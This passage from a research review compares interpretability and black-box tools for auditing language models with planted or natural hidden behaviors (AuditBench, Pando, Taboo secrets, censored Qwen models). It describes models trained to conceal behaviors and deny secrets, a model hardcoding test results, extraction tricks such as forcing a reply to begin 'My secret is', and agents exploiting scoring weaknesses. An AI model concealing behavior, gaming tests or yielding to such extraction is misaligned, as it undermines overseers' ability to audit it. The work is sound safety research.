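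The planting also made questioning easier. Given an empty prompt, the model wrote about reward-model errors in 2.4% of its outputs. One of the researchers called this purely an artifact of the training, and expected that the rate would have been about zero if they had mixed the documents into the model's original training data.

Four teams are too few to rank tools, as Anthropic acknowledges, and people can't repeat an audit once they know the answer. *AuditBench* instead uses an AI agent, which can audit the same model as often as researchers like.

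### Thirteen toolkits on 56 models

Sheshadri and colleagues tested their agent, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, with ordinary chat alone and with each of twelve added tools. Three of the black-box tools let the agent get around the usual chat format by forcing the opening words of a reply, having the model write the user's next message, or having it continue raw text with no chat formatting. Each of these tools also had a scaffolded version, in which a second model writes 20 or 100 varied prompts, runs them all and returns the results. Another tool gave the agent transcripts from Petri, an automated auditor that works from a list of starting scenarios and holds long conversations with a model.

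| Added to ordinary chat | Agent's success over all 56 models |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Forced openings, user messages or raw text, without scaffolding | 34.5–35.0% |
| Petri transcripts | 30.9% |
| Scaffolded raw text | 58.0% |
| Scaffolded user messages | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded forced openings | 51.6% |
| Steering toward honesty (white-box) | 22.3% |

The black-box tools improved on chat only when they were used with scaffolding, in which case they added between 16.1 and 22.5 percentage points.

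The value of white-box tools depended on how the builders had trained the models. To stop a model from confessing its behavior, Sheshadri and colleagues used either supervised fine-tuning on cleaned-up replies or a method called KTO, which also penalizes the original confessions. Combined with the two ways of planting the behavior, this gives four groups of 14 models:

| Behavior planted with | Trained not to confess with | Average uplift from the five white-box tools |
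|---|---|---|
| Synthetic documents | Supervised fine-tuning | +6.7 points |
| Transcripts | Supervised fine-tuning | Less than 1 point either way |
| Synthetic documents | KTO | −3.5 points |
| Transcripts | KTO | −3.8 points |

White-box tools clearly helped in only one group, which was also the easiest to audit, with an average success rate of 51.3% across all tools. The hardest group, transcripts with KTO, averaged 22.2%, and no tool beat plain chat there by more than 2.1 points.

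Synthetic documents state the behavior outright, which probably makes it easier for a model to describe. Sheshadri and colleagues report that before any training against confession, document-trained models confessed on about 51% of prompts and transcript-trained ones on about 9%. Documents of this kind also left the readable traces that Minder and colleagues found.

The way the researchers tuned the tools may also have contributed. Sheshadri and colleagues chose the steering strength and the filters for the SAE and logit lens using 12 development models, none of which had the tougher KTO training. One of the 12 is the model in their main example of an SAE helping, which expresses skepticism toward AI regulation. The agent identified this behavior in 1 of 16 runs with chat and 8 of 16 with the SAE. Even on this model, the agent succeeded in 14 runs with activation oracles, and in 15 each with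 scaffolded forced openings and scaffolded raw text.

The success of the best black-box tool also depends heavily on the testbed. Scaffolded raw text succeeded in 86.6% of runs on document-trained models with supervised fine-tuning and 82.6% on those with KTO. Its average over all four groups was 58.0%, so it must have succeeded in only about 31% of runs on transcript-trained models. A model trained on 40,000 documents about its own behavior will tend to write more of them when asked to continue a piece of text. The artifact view's objection to white-box tools therefore applies equally to this black-box tool.

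On the other hand, the builders trained the models to resist questioning and did nothing to make their activations harder to read, which might favor white-box tools. One commenter on the announcement by Sheshadri and colleagues had expected it to, and was surprised that the training hurt white-box tools as much as black-box ones. The commenter saw this as meaningful evidence against using interpretability for audits. Another agreed but thought it was mostly evidence against today's tools, since researchers have explored only a small part of what is possible with access to a model's internals.

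### Evidence that the agent doesn't use

Sheshadri and colleagues also checked whether each tool produced useful evidence without the agent. In one check, a language model that already knew the planted behavior judged whether each output pointed to it. Tools that did well on these checks often failed to help the agent, which Sheshadri and colleagues call the tool-to-agent gap.

Part of the gap comes from the check itself, because a clue is much easier to recognize when you already know the answer. One model cheats on impossible programming problems by hardcoding the expected test results. The SAE turned up a feature about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which is a strong hint in hindsight. In response, the agent asked generic questions about puzzles and coding but never tested for hardcoding.

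Agents also made poor use of good tools. They never used raw text completion in two-thirds of the runs that offered it. When they could set the opening words of the model's reply, they often chose words the model would probably have written anyway. Scaffolding makes these decisions for the agent, which is probably why it helped so much.

Other tools did harm by misleading the agent. Models steered toward honesty often admitted to misbehavior they didn't have, and the agent then investigated it. Agents that read Petri's summaries asked the model about a third as many questions as agents with chat alone, and half of these agents used their questions to pursue ideas from Petri, such as a supposed drive for self-preservation. On the easiest group of models, Petri lowered the agent's success by 5 points and honesty steering by 11.

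Since Petri is a black-box tool, the gap isn't limited to interpretability. But it makes any low score for a white-box tool hard to interpret, because the tool may have found nothing, or it may have found the answer and passed it to an agent that couldn't use it. A more capable agent than Claude Haiku 4.5 might narrow the gap without any change to the tools.

### Secrets that a model doesn't need in order to refuse

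Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, removed most of the agent's choices. A small language model saw one exchange and the output of one tool, then guessed the secret. There were three kinds of secret:

| Model organism | What it knows | How it uses the secret |
|---|---|---|
| Taboo | A word, such as "gold" | Gives hints but never says the word |
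| User gender | Whether the user is male or female | Gives advice that suits that gender but denies knowing it |
| Hidden instruction | An encoded instruction in the prompt, such as to reply in Polish | Follows the instruction but won't reveal it |

On ordinary requests, the logit lens and SAEs helped the guesser in most settings. The same readings from the original model generally didn't help, so the tools were detecting something the training had added.

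Cywiński and colleagues then used direct questions about the secret to compare these tools with black-box attacks. Forcing the model to begin its reply with words like "My secret is" worked over 90% of the time for the user's gender and the hidden instruction, as did having the model write the user's side of the conversation. White-box tools also helped, but less. A model can refuse to answer "What's my gender?" without using what it knows about the user's gender, so in many refusals there was little for the tools to detect.

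This makes the comparison a little unfair to white-box tools, because an auditor who had them could choose a question that makes the model use its secret. If the secret is gender, that might be a request for health advice, though the advice itself might give the secret away to anyone who read it.

The black-box attacks' lead varied with the secret. White-box tools did better on Taboo than on the other two secrets. A simple forced opening did worse there, because training had strongly suppressed the English word, and asking for the word in another language helped get around this. Cywiński and colleagues still rank attacks based on forced text first in all three settings, but on Taboo the success of these attacks depends partly on whether someone has thought of the right trick.

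The training mix could also affect the comparison. The Taboo models learned from only 300 conversations about the secret word, and Cywiński and colleagues worried that so little data could leave the kind of bias that Minder and colleagues described, which would make white-box tools unrealistically effective. To prevent this, they added ten times as much unrelated chat to the training data.

### The same ten examples for every method

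*Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) controlled both how the models explained their decisions and what each method could see. Its 720 small models follow hidden yes-or-no rules in three scenarios, including buying a car. Each rule uses one to four of the ten input fields, such as a car's brand, color and horsepower. A third of the models learned to explain their rule truthfully, a third learned to give a confident false explanation based on other fields, and a third got no training in explanation.

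Every method used the same ten randomly chosen inputs and the model's answers to them. GPT-5.1 read these along with the output of one tool and wrote a rule, which GPT-4.1 used to predict the model's answers to 90 new inputs. The score is the share of predictions that were correct.

| Method | No explanation | True explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| RelP (gradient-based) | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
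| Plain gradients | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| SAE | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Logit lens | 74.6% | 72.8% | 75.5% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |
| Ten examples plus the model's explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Ten examples only | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| Vote among decision trees | 77.1% | 76.3% | 78.5% |

When models explained themselves truthfully, asking them was the best method. When they gave no explanation or a false one, only the gradient methods did noticeably better than the ten examples alone. RelP gained 4.7 and 3.7 points in these two cases, and plain gradients gained 2.9 and 2.6. The SAE, the logit lens and circuit tracing never gained more than half a point.

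A gradient measures how much the model's preference for "yes" over "no" would change if the input changed slightly. For a field j, the plain gradient score is

gⱼ = Σₜ ‖∂Δ/∂xₜ‖, summed over the tokens t that make up the field

where Δ is the model's score for "yes" minus its score for "no", and xₜ is the vector that represents token t at the input. A field that the rule ignores should get a low score even if the model represents it clearly. RelP is a refinement that uses different rules for passing credit back through the network.

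For 80 of the car-buying models, Zhong and colleagues then measured how much of the variation in each tool's scores depended on which field it was scoring, and how much more depended on whether that field was part of the rule.

| Tool | Explained by which field it is | Added by whether the rule uses it |
|---|---|---|
| RelP | 3.4% | 55.5% |
| Plain gradients | 5.3% | 19.0% |
| Logit lens | 46.8% | 2.3% |
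| SAE, raw activations | 10.2% | 2.1% |
| SAE, weighted by gradients | 0.5% | 0.1% |

The logit lens mostly showed that the model was processing a brand name or a color, which is true whatever the model does with it. This is a good explanation of why the tool didn't help. (The training recipe may also have played a part, which is why Wang and colleagues ran the same test on both the original and the retrained organisms.)

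Pando warns that the gradient methods' gains may be harder to get in real audits, because each field in its inputs has its own words. Adding up the gradients over those words gives exactly one score per field. But a model that flatters users who seem insecure is responding to something that no particular word expresses, so it isn't clear which gradients to add up.

The last row of the first table for Pando gives the score of a simple program that takes a majority vote among decision trees consistent with the ten examples. RelP beats it by 2.6 points when there is no explanation and by only 0.2 when the explanation is false, while plain gradients roughly match it. The program has an unfair advantage because it was written with the knowledge that the rule is a decision tree, which nobody would have about a real model. Still, its score shows that GPT-5.1 wasn't getting everything it could from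 the ten examples, so some of the gradients' measured advantage may come from making up for that.

Pando reports a similar tool-to-agent gap. For rules that used four fields, RelP raised GPT-5.1's F1 for naming the right fields by 22.7 points. But accuracy rose by only 3.6 points, because the agent also needs to know the thresholds, such as how much horsepower is enough.

### Equal inputs or equal cost

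*Pando* criticizes *AuditBench* for running Petri with a high budget while giving the agent SAE results for only a fixed set of 50 prompts. *Pando* accepts that this may be justifiable in practice, but aims to compare methods on the same information.

Petri's large budget can't explain why black-box tools won, because Petri did worse than chat alone. It had about 318 conversations of up to 15 turns for each model, and the agent could read the 50 most suspicious.

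The objection is more convincing for the scaffolded tools. The agent could call them repeatedly, getting up to 100 new prompts each time and giving hints about what to try next. It couldn't control the SAE, logit lens or activation oracles this way, and they returned the same results for the same 50 prompts every time. Scaffolding raised the success of raw text completion by about 23 points, but the SAE had no equivalent. One test would be to let the second model write 100 prompts and return the SAE features for each. But lack of control doesn't explain everything, because the agent chose its own prompts for honesty steering and still did badly.

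Giving every method the same inputs is the better way to find out whether a tool adds information. Zhong and colleagues prove that, for the best possible predictor,

gain in accuracy from the tool ≤ √(I/2)

where I is the information (in nats) that the tool's output carries about the model's next answer, beyond the new input, the examples and any explanation. If the tool only repeats what anyone could learn by asking, I is zero and so is the gain. A real agent can do worse than this and even lose accuracy, as honesty steering did to the agent in *AuditBench*.

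Giving every method the same inputs removes the main strength of questioning, which is that an auditor can choose each question after seeing the last answer. Pando's ten inputs are random, and the agent can't ask for more. With only three inputs, RelP's lead over the examples alone was about 10 points when models gave no explanation or a false one, and the lead shrank as the number of inputs grew. An auditor who can run the model will often find it easier to ask more questions than to set up a white-box tool. A version of Pando with budgets is under consideration, but its results would depend on how well each method chooses its prompts.

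Comparing methods at equal cost is closer to what an auditor needs, but it requires deciding how to count the cost of building a tool. If a tool costs F to build and c for each audit, its cost per audit over n audits is F/n + c. Suppose a white-box tool costs $20,000 to build and $20 per audit, while a black-box search that works equally well costs $120 per audit. The white-box tool is cheaper only after 200 audits. A company that audits every version of its models might reach that number quickly, but an outside auditor might never reach it. Outside auditors also generally have only black-box access before a model's release, according to Cywiński and colleagues.

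In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained one small set of extra weights on 682 models with known planted behaviors. Adding these weights to a new model makes it describe what it has learned. This white-box tool has the best reported result on *AuditBench*, where the agent succeeded in 59% of runs with it, compared with 53% with the next-best method. Sheshadri and colleagues later fixed a fault in the KTO training data, reran everything and reported 58.0% for scaffolded raw text, so the tool's lead may be smaller than it looked.

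Building hundreds of models is expensive, and the tool is trained on the behaviors planted in them. When a model has no planted behavior, the tool tends to report one from its training set. Shenoy and colleagues also tested two behaviors that were already in the starting model before they trained the tool. The tool reported these in 8% and 10% of replies, compared with 22% and 26% when the behaviors were added afterward. Those rates still beat the 0% from direct questioning, but the tool is best at describing the most recent changes to a model.

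Neither *AuditBench* nor Pando compares tools using equal amounts of computation. *AuditBench* limits the agent's output to 25,000 tokens but doesn't count the computation done by the tools. A more useful comparison would report each tool's success rate at several levels of total computation. If extra questions stopped helping the auditor while a white-box tool still improved its success rate, the auditor would know when the tool was worth using.

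## Why the advantage disappears on naturally occurring behavior

*AuditBench* and *Pando* reach different conclusions about which tools help an investigator, but both test only behaviors that their builders planted. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen and colleagues measured uplift on behaviors that nobody planted.

### Finding a cause by editing the prompt

Karvonen and colleagues' pipeline starts from ordinary prompts, over 90% of them from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. For each target model, they took 4,714 prompts and sampled 30 responses to each. Claude Opus 4.6 read the responses and flagged anything unexpected that happened at least 30% of the time. It also wrote a yes-or-no question that defined the behavior, which another model used to grade every later response. An Opus agent then ran 10 to 15 experiments, in which it edited the prompt, sampled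 30 new responses, and measured how much the rate of the behavior changed. A judge scored how well the experiments supported the agent's explanation, and the researchers kept investigations that scored at least 8 out of 10. Each investigation cost about $2.

In one investigation, a user had asked Gemma 3 27B to explain a 50-line animation script. The script contained a function, randomNum(max, min), that multiplies a random number between 0 and 1 by max, rounds down and adds min. So randomNum(10, 2) returns a number from 2 to 11. Gemma usually gave the range as 2 to 9, as if max were an upper limit. The agent tried these edits, among others:

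| Edit to the prompt | Responses with the wrong range |
|---|---|
| None | 87% (26 of 30) |
| Rename max and min to a and b | 3% (1 of 30) |
| Rename only max | About 17% |
| Rename only min | About 7% |
| Rename them to upper and lower | 57% |
| Show the function without the rest of the script | 93% |
| Add a comment explaining what max and min do | 73% |

Gemma traced each step of the arithmetic correctly, and its error came only from the pair of names in the script.

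Karvonen and colleagues turned such experiments into claims that a particular edit would change the rate of the behavior by at least 30 percentage points. They counted a claim as true if the edit moved the rate by at least 50 points, counted it as false if the edit moved the rate by at most 15, and discarded everything in between. Renaming the parameters to a and b moved the rate by 83 points, so the claim about that edit is true. A claim about removing the rest of the script would be false. The edit to upper and lower moved the rate by 30 points, so it gives no claim. With 30 responses on each side, the measured change has a standard error of up to 13 points, so an edit with no effect will almost never appear to move the rate by 50.

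The false claims are hard to dismiss because each comes from a hypothesis the agent thought worth testing. The researchers also filtered out claims with a vague mechanism, edits that changed several things at once, and results that did not reproduce. This left 1,294 claims about Gemma and 1,497 about the smaller Qwen3-8B.

### Three tools against a reader of the transcript

A predictor agent received a transcript and a claim, and estimated the probability that the claim was true. The baseline agent had only these, while each of the other agents could also call one tool up to five times. With an activation oracle, the agent chose a stretch of the transcript and asked a question about its activations. With a natural-language autoencoder, it chose up to 32 tokens per call and got a description of the activation at each. With an SAE, it got the 15 most active features at each chosen token, with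 their labels.

Claude Opus 4.8 was the main predictor. Because Opus models had also built the dataset, Karvonen and colleagues repeated the Gemma test with predictors from two other companies. These are the AUCs:

| Predictor | Transcript only | With activation oracle | With autoencoder | With SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
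| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool improved on the transcript for any predictor, and two tools made Gemini's predictions considerably worse. With Opus as the predictor, no tool beat the baseline on Qwen3-8B either.

The researchers tried many ways to make the tools help. They varied the limits from 2 to 10 calls per claim and from 16 to 64 tokens per call. Across these settings, the change in AUC ranged from −0.012 to +0.004, and every confidence interval included zero. For short transcripts, they gave the agent the autoencoder's description of every token, so it could not miss the important one. They trained more activation oracles for Qwen3-8B and also ran the model with written reasoning. They removed the quality filters, which raised the number of Gemma claims to 4,433. Neither these changes nor the overnight search for better prompts produced any uplift.

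The agents did use the tools' output. Opus changed its yes-or-no answer on 8% to 16% of claims, depending on the tool and on whether the claim was true, and most of these changes were toward predicting no effect. With the autoencoder, accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on true claims and rose from 74% to 81% on false ones. Accuracy across all claims fell by about two points. AUC barely moved because it depends only on how the agent ranks the claims, and becoming more skeptical about all of them leaves the ranking unchanged.

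### Causes that are already in the prompt

Karvonen and colleagues think auditing games reward a simple strategy of looking for content that does not belong. In their earlier work on activation oracles, they could recover a Taboo model's secret word by reading which concepts were active just before the model's reply and picking out any that did not appear in the conversation. If someone asks for a hint and the activations contain "hint", "game" and "gold", the odd one out is "gold". A constant shift from narrow fine-tuning makes this even easier, because the planted subject then turns up on unrelated text too.

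The same strategy finds nothing in the randomNum case. The activations might contain "max", "min", "range" and "random", but all of these are in the script, along with dozens of other things that could have caused the mistake. An investigator needs to know which of them the model relied on.

The tools' outputs nearly always described both the feature that the edit would change and the behavior, but they rarely included a statement that one caused the other. A language model searched the autoencoder's descriptions for an explicit statement of this link and found one for only 3 of 479 true claims (0.6%). Searching every token, instead of only those the agent had chosen, raised this to 1.2%. An SAE's output is a list of features, so it cannot include such a statement.

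Weaker clues were common but added little. A judge who didn't know which claims were true found some supporting evidence in the autoencoder's output for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones. Alone, these clues predicted whether a claim was true with an AUC of 0.60, compared with 0.77 for the transcript on the same claims. Adding them to the transcript-based prediction raised its AUC by 0.001, apparently because the transcript reader already had most of the information.

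Two examples from earlier runs show how an agent can be right or wrong for the same reason:

| | Chatbot advice | Twitch request |
|---|---|---|
| Behavior | Gemma recommends MiniLM for a chatbot, though MiniLM can't generate text | Gemma looks up the channel "xqc", which the user never mentioned |
| Edit | Add that the chatbot must reply in natural language | Change a default value of "xqc" in an unrelated tool's description |
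| What the autoencoder showed | Nothing about which models can generate text | Repeated references to famous streamers |
| Probability that the edit matters | Fell from 0.50 to 0.25 | Fell from 0.56 to 0.32 |
| Actual result | No effect | The behavior disappeared |

In both cases, the agent found no sign of the proposed cause and became more doubtful by about the same amount. The added doubt wasn't justified, because the tool doesn't usually reveal real causes.

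The explanation fits the results well, but Karvonen and colleagues did not test it directly. Their experiment differs from an auditing game in two ways. The behavior is natural, and the agent already knows what the behavior is and has to judge its cause. Researchers could separate the effects of these differences by asking the same kind of question about a planted behavior, for example whether changing one phrase would stop a model organism from flattering the user.

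*Pando* comes close to this control. Its planted rules depend on fields visible in the prompt, and there too the SAE gave almost no uplift, while gradient methods helped. So the important difference may be whether the answer is foreign to the prompt or a link between things already in it. Planted behaviors can be of either type, although auditing games have mostly used the first.

Earlier work had raised doubts about what a description of activations adds. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) found that on some tasks used to evaluate such descriptions, a language model could do as well from the input text alone. A tool can pass such a test by recovering what the prompt said, which doesn't help someone who already has the prompt.

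### Planted hints and general questions

A similar contrast appears in work on training models to give honest reasoning. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) reward a model when its written reasoning helps a second model, the simulator, predict how the first would answer a changed question. In one setting, they planted a hint in the question, such as a professor's opinion about the answer, and the simulator had to predict the answer without the hint. In the other, a language model wrote related questions, for instance by changing "most" to "least". Training improved the score by 35 points with planted hints and by 2 points with the related questions.

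The two numbers are not on the same scale. For hints, Hase and Potts used

G-mean = √(share of influenced answers caught × share of uninfluenced answers cleared)

and for general questions they used plain accuracy. Suppose a hint changes 35% of a model's answers, and training raises the share of these that a monitor catches from 12% to 47%, with no false alarms. G-mean rises from 35% to 69%, a gain of 34 points, but accuracy rises by only 12 points (35% of 35). That is still six times the gain on general questions, so the metric probably explains part of the contrast but not all of it.

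The 2-point gain also overstates how much the reasoning improved. On two of the four datasets, a simulator that saw only the model's answers improved as well, so the gain there came mostly from the answers becoming more predictable. On general questions from MMLU, training brought no improvement.

Even changing the kind of hint removed most of the benefit. Training on hints in favor of an answer raised G-mean from 34% to 72% on hints of that kind, but only from 53% to 57% on hints against an answer, such as a comment marking an option as incorrect. A model can do well on persuasive hints by learning to admit that it followed someone's suggestion, but that helps little when the cause is a misleading parameter name.

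This is a training method, not a tool for reading activations, and Hase and Potts trained separate models for the two settings. The result is therefore not direct evidence about auditing tools, but it is a second case in which a method did far better when researchers had supplied the cause themselves.

Karvonen and colleagues did find transfer in the opposite direction. Models trained to predict the outcomes of the study's natural prompt edits also got better at recognizing when a planted hint had influenced them. Hase and Potts, by contrast, saw no transfer between their two settings. Natural cases are more varied, which may be why training on them carried over to hints.

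### How much the null result covers

The agents could read activations but not change them, so the test left out the methods best suited to showing causes, such as switching SAE features on and off. Gradients are harder to classify, because they only require reading the model but estimate what a small edit would do. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that recovering causes might require access to a model's weights or circuits, which would mean that their three tools targeted the wrong parts of the model.

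The activations might also contain the link in a form that current tools miss. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) reports that better training raised an oracle's score from 0.244 to 0.435, where 0 is chance, on a new benchmark covering problems such as vagueness and invented details. That leaves a lot of room for improvement. But Karvonen and colleagues trained extra oracles on similar data and got no uplift, so general improvements of this kind may not be enough. They propose training tools on their own prompt-edit data instead.

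Nobody knows the best possible score on the test. If some edits have effects that are impossible to predict without running them, a transcript reader with an AUC of 0.81 might already be near the limit, and even an excellent tool would show no uplift. The training experiments give some indication of how much room there is. Trained models answered claims about themselves, and Karvonen and colleagues compared them with Opus reading the transcript:

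| Claims | Qwen3-8B, lead over Opus | Qwen3.5-397B, lead over Opus |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered | −0.001 | +0.013 |
| All | +0.015 | +0.033 |

The leads over the transcript reader are statistically significant only on the full set of claims. They come mainly from claims with vague mechanisms, so a transcript reader could have scored higher there. The tools also gave no uplift on the full set of Gemma claims, so a low ceiling is less likely to explain the null result. On the filtered claims, which provide the main result, nothing has yet clearly beaten the transcript reader.

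These gains don't seem to come from a model's access to its own internals. When Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B on data about each other, each model predicted the other's behavior as accurately as the other predicted its own. The training examples taught them how the model being predicted tends to behave, which another model can learn too.

A more serious limitation is how the researchers selected behaviors. They included a behavior only if it was common and an agent could isolate its cause by editing the prompt. This leaves out rare behaviors, unstated beliefs about being tested, and causes in the training data. More capable models also had fewer suitable behaviors. The same prompts yielded 1,076 filtered claims for Qwen3.5-397B and 1,497 for Qwen3-8B, so the test may cover less of what people want explained as models become more capable.

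These results only partly fit the last-resort view. They support its complaint that tools lose to simple methods, but not its explanation, which is that the tools work and simple methods work just as well. Here the autoencoder's output hardly ever contained the link, and its clues were a much worse guide than the transcript. The clues added nothing because the transcript reader was already strong, but that doesn't explain why the clues themselves were weak.

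### White-box methods that won on natural behavior

*Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Xiao and Aranguri, 2026) used activations to explain a behavior that nobody had planted in OLMo 2. The model refuses many harmful requests but sometimes complies if the user adds a harmless instruction such as "no more than 50 words". On 120 such prompts, it complied in 7.6% of responses, whereas it almost never did before its preference training.

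They wanted to know which of the 378,341 preference pairs were responsible. They took 150 prompts that produced the behavior and, for each, subtracted the average activation on a harmless reply from the average on a harmful one. The mean of these differences is a vector v. Each training pair gives a similar vector d, the activation on the preferred reply minus the activation on the rejected one, and its score is

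score = (v · d) / (‖v‖ ‖d‖)

A high score means that training on the pair should push the model toward the harmful behavior. Many of the top pairs had faulty labels, with the preferred reply complying with a harmful request and the rejected one refusing it. Xiao and Aranguri then removed the top pairs, or switched their labels, and retrained the model. These are the rates of harmful replies afterward:

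| How they ranked the pairs | 3,000 removed | 12,000 removed | 30,000 removed | 30,000 switched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activations | 5.1% | 3.3% | 2.9% | 1.7% |
| Gradients | 3.8% | 3.1% | 5.8% | 2.5% |
| Language model rating toxicity | 3.5% | 3.9% | 3.6% | 3.7% |
| At random | 6.8% | 8.2% | 6.7% | 5.0% |

The activation method has the lowest rate in both columns for 30,000 pairs, but it was the worst of the three real methods when only 3,000 were removed. With the best number of removals for each method, the rates are 2.9%, 3.1% and 3.5%. These differences are small compared with the variation among the random removals, and the reported error margins don't include variation between training runs. The activation method's lead is larger when labels are switched, although a language model that also rated how well replies followed instructions reached 2.5%. The activation method's most secure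 advantage is cost, at about $30 compared with $320 for gradients and $500 for the language model.

Even with these qualifications, the result is a success for a white-box method against sensible baselines, and it fits the explanation for the other failures. The answer was in the training data, so a transcript reader didn't already have it. The researchers could also compare harmful with harmless replies instead of relying on a description of one activation to reveal a cause. But they needed the full training data, and they studied only one behavior in one family of models.

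Xiao and Aranguri had first noticed the behavior by grouping prompts and training pairs with similar activation differences, then reading the groups. They had no black-box baseline for this discovery step, such as having a language model compare the outputs of the two versions. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) found that an improved method of that sort described differences between models about as well as an SAE-based method.

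Another positive result comes from training a model to report on itself. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) adds a separate "observer" role to Qwen3.6-27B, which shares the model's weights and answers questions about what its assistant role has done. This counts as a white-box method because it changes the weights. The tests covered flattery, lying under pressure, cheating on coding tasks and similar behavior in the original model:

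| Method | Average AUC |
|---|---|
| Observer | 0.907 |
| Training the assistant to be honest | 0.864 |
| A different model reading the transcript | 0.828 |
| Activation oracle | 0.796 |
| Asking the assistant | 0.776 |

On average, the observer clearly beat the transcript reader, which again beat the activation oracle. Nobody had planted these behaviors, but most of the prompts were designed to provoke them. On the cases closest to ordinary use, in which the model claimed to be human or to have run code, the observer only matched the best baseline. The averages also depend on the answer format. When each method could reason before stating a probability, the observer scored 0.823 and an external monitor scored 0.822.

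Two outside models trained on the same data scored only 0.684 and 0.647, so sharing weights may have helped the observer. The evidence for this is limited, because an outside monitor without that training scored 0.828. Something about the training seems to have suited the two models badly.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also checked their autoencoder's reports that a model suspected it was being tested. These reports were more common on test transcripts than on real use, and less common after the researchers rewrote the tests to be more realistic. This is evidence that the tool is accurate, but not that it offers an advantage over reading the transcripts, because a reader could also tell that some looked more like tests.

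*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) compared a wider range of methods on a behavior that came from ordinary training. Chinese developers train their models to avoid or misstate politically sensitive facts, but the models sometimes give the right answer anyway, so they must know it. The researchers wrote 90 test questions with over 1,500 known facts and tried to detect false answers from two Qwen3 models. Asking the same model whether an answer was accurate, as if another model had written it, worked almost as well as asking an uncensored model. Linear probes did worse than this on one model and about equally well on the other, but used less compute. SAEs showed no clear benefit.

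Fine-tuning the smaller model's weights on honest answers about unrelated subjects recovered far more facts than any other method, raising the share recovered over ten attempts from 26% to 73%. Training on ordinary chat data also helped, so part of the gain may come from weakening the censorship rather than teaching honesty.

Having a model write the user's side of the conversation, a black-box technique, also lost its advantage on these models. It had worked well on the secrets that Cywiński and colleagues planted, but when Casademunt and colleagues tried it on the censored models, the answers were less honest than those to ordinary questions. The larger model usually went on to reply to the user's message, and that reply was nearly always still censored.

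## Whether better-built testbeds can remove the bias

If a method's advantage depends on how researchers built the testbed, a better testbed might give a more trustworthy answer. Two Anthropic studies from 2026 give some idea of what helps. In both, AI agents searched for training methods. They tried far more ideas than people could and exploited weaknesses in the scoring that a few human attempts might never have revealed.

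### Agents that search for training methods

In April, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, set nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents to work on weak-to-strong supervision. The task is to train a strong model using only a weaker model's labels, as a stand-in for people supervising AI that is more capable than they are. The score is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (trained student's score − weak teacher's score) / (score with correct labels − weak teacher's score)

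The student was Qwen3-4B-Base, and the teacher was the much smaller Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four known methods on a chat preference dataset and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days.

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports tests of two of the agents' methods on subjects the agents hadn't used in their search. The best method scored 0.94 on math and 0.47 on coding, which was still about twice the human baseline. The second-best scored 0.75 on math but made coding performance worse.

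The team then tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. It gained 0.5 points, which is within the noise. Anthropic describes this as the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues say it was one that had scored 0.78 on the chat data, so the method that scored 0.97 may never have been tested this way. They also suspect they set the method up badly. It relies on which of two replies the model prefers, and they measured this only by asking the model for a single letter, A or B.

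The August study is by Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. (Anthropic's blog has a version titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*.) Teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents each tried to reduce one of ten failures, such as deception or compliance with jailbreaks, in models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. On each benchmark, the researchers measured how much of the gap to a perfect score a method closed:

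closed = (score after training − original score) / (1 − original score)

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of this fraction over three to five benchmarks. A method that closes 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third has an ordinary average of 53%, but its geometric mean is zero. This makes it hard to rank high on the leaderboard by exploiting one benchmark.

For all ten failures, the top method beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents never saw. The researchers also retrained larger models, up to 4.7 times the original size, and the gains held.

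| | April | August |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Learn from a weak model's labels | Reduce one of ten alignment failures |
| Search used | One chat dataset | Three to five benchmarks per failure |
| Main comparison | Four methods that researchers had tuned | The untrained model |
| Test on a larger model | Claude Sonnet 4, no significant gain | Open models up to 4.7 times larger, gain kept |

### What the contrast can show

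The studies differ in nearly every respect, so having to satisfy several benchmarks at once may not be why the agents' August methods carried over. Beating an untrained model is much easier than beating a tuned method, and transferring a method to a somewhat larger open model is easier than transferring it to a production system at Anthropic.

Better evidence comes from experiments within the August study. Chen and colleagues gave one team a single benchmark for prompt injection, where a model obeys instructions hidden in the data it is processing. The winning method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark, but on two other prompt-injection benchmarks it closed 2.0% of the gap and widened it by 11.9%. They repeated the test with three jailbreak teams, each using a different benchmark. All three teams raised their scores on their own benchmarks, but their winning methods changed the average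 score on the measures they hadn't used by no more than 0.03. So using several benchmarks probably helped, although the evidence covers only two of the ten failures.

Some hidden benchmarks were closer than others to the ones the agents used. For power seeking, the hidden test was a different set of games from the same collection. For prompt injection, it was a new dataset in which the model acts as an agent with tools. The researchers also used the hidden benchmark to choose which leading method to try on larger models, so it was no longer an untouched test. They did not use Petri, the automated auditor, to make that choice. Petri rated the chosen methods safer than the untrained model on almost every failure.

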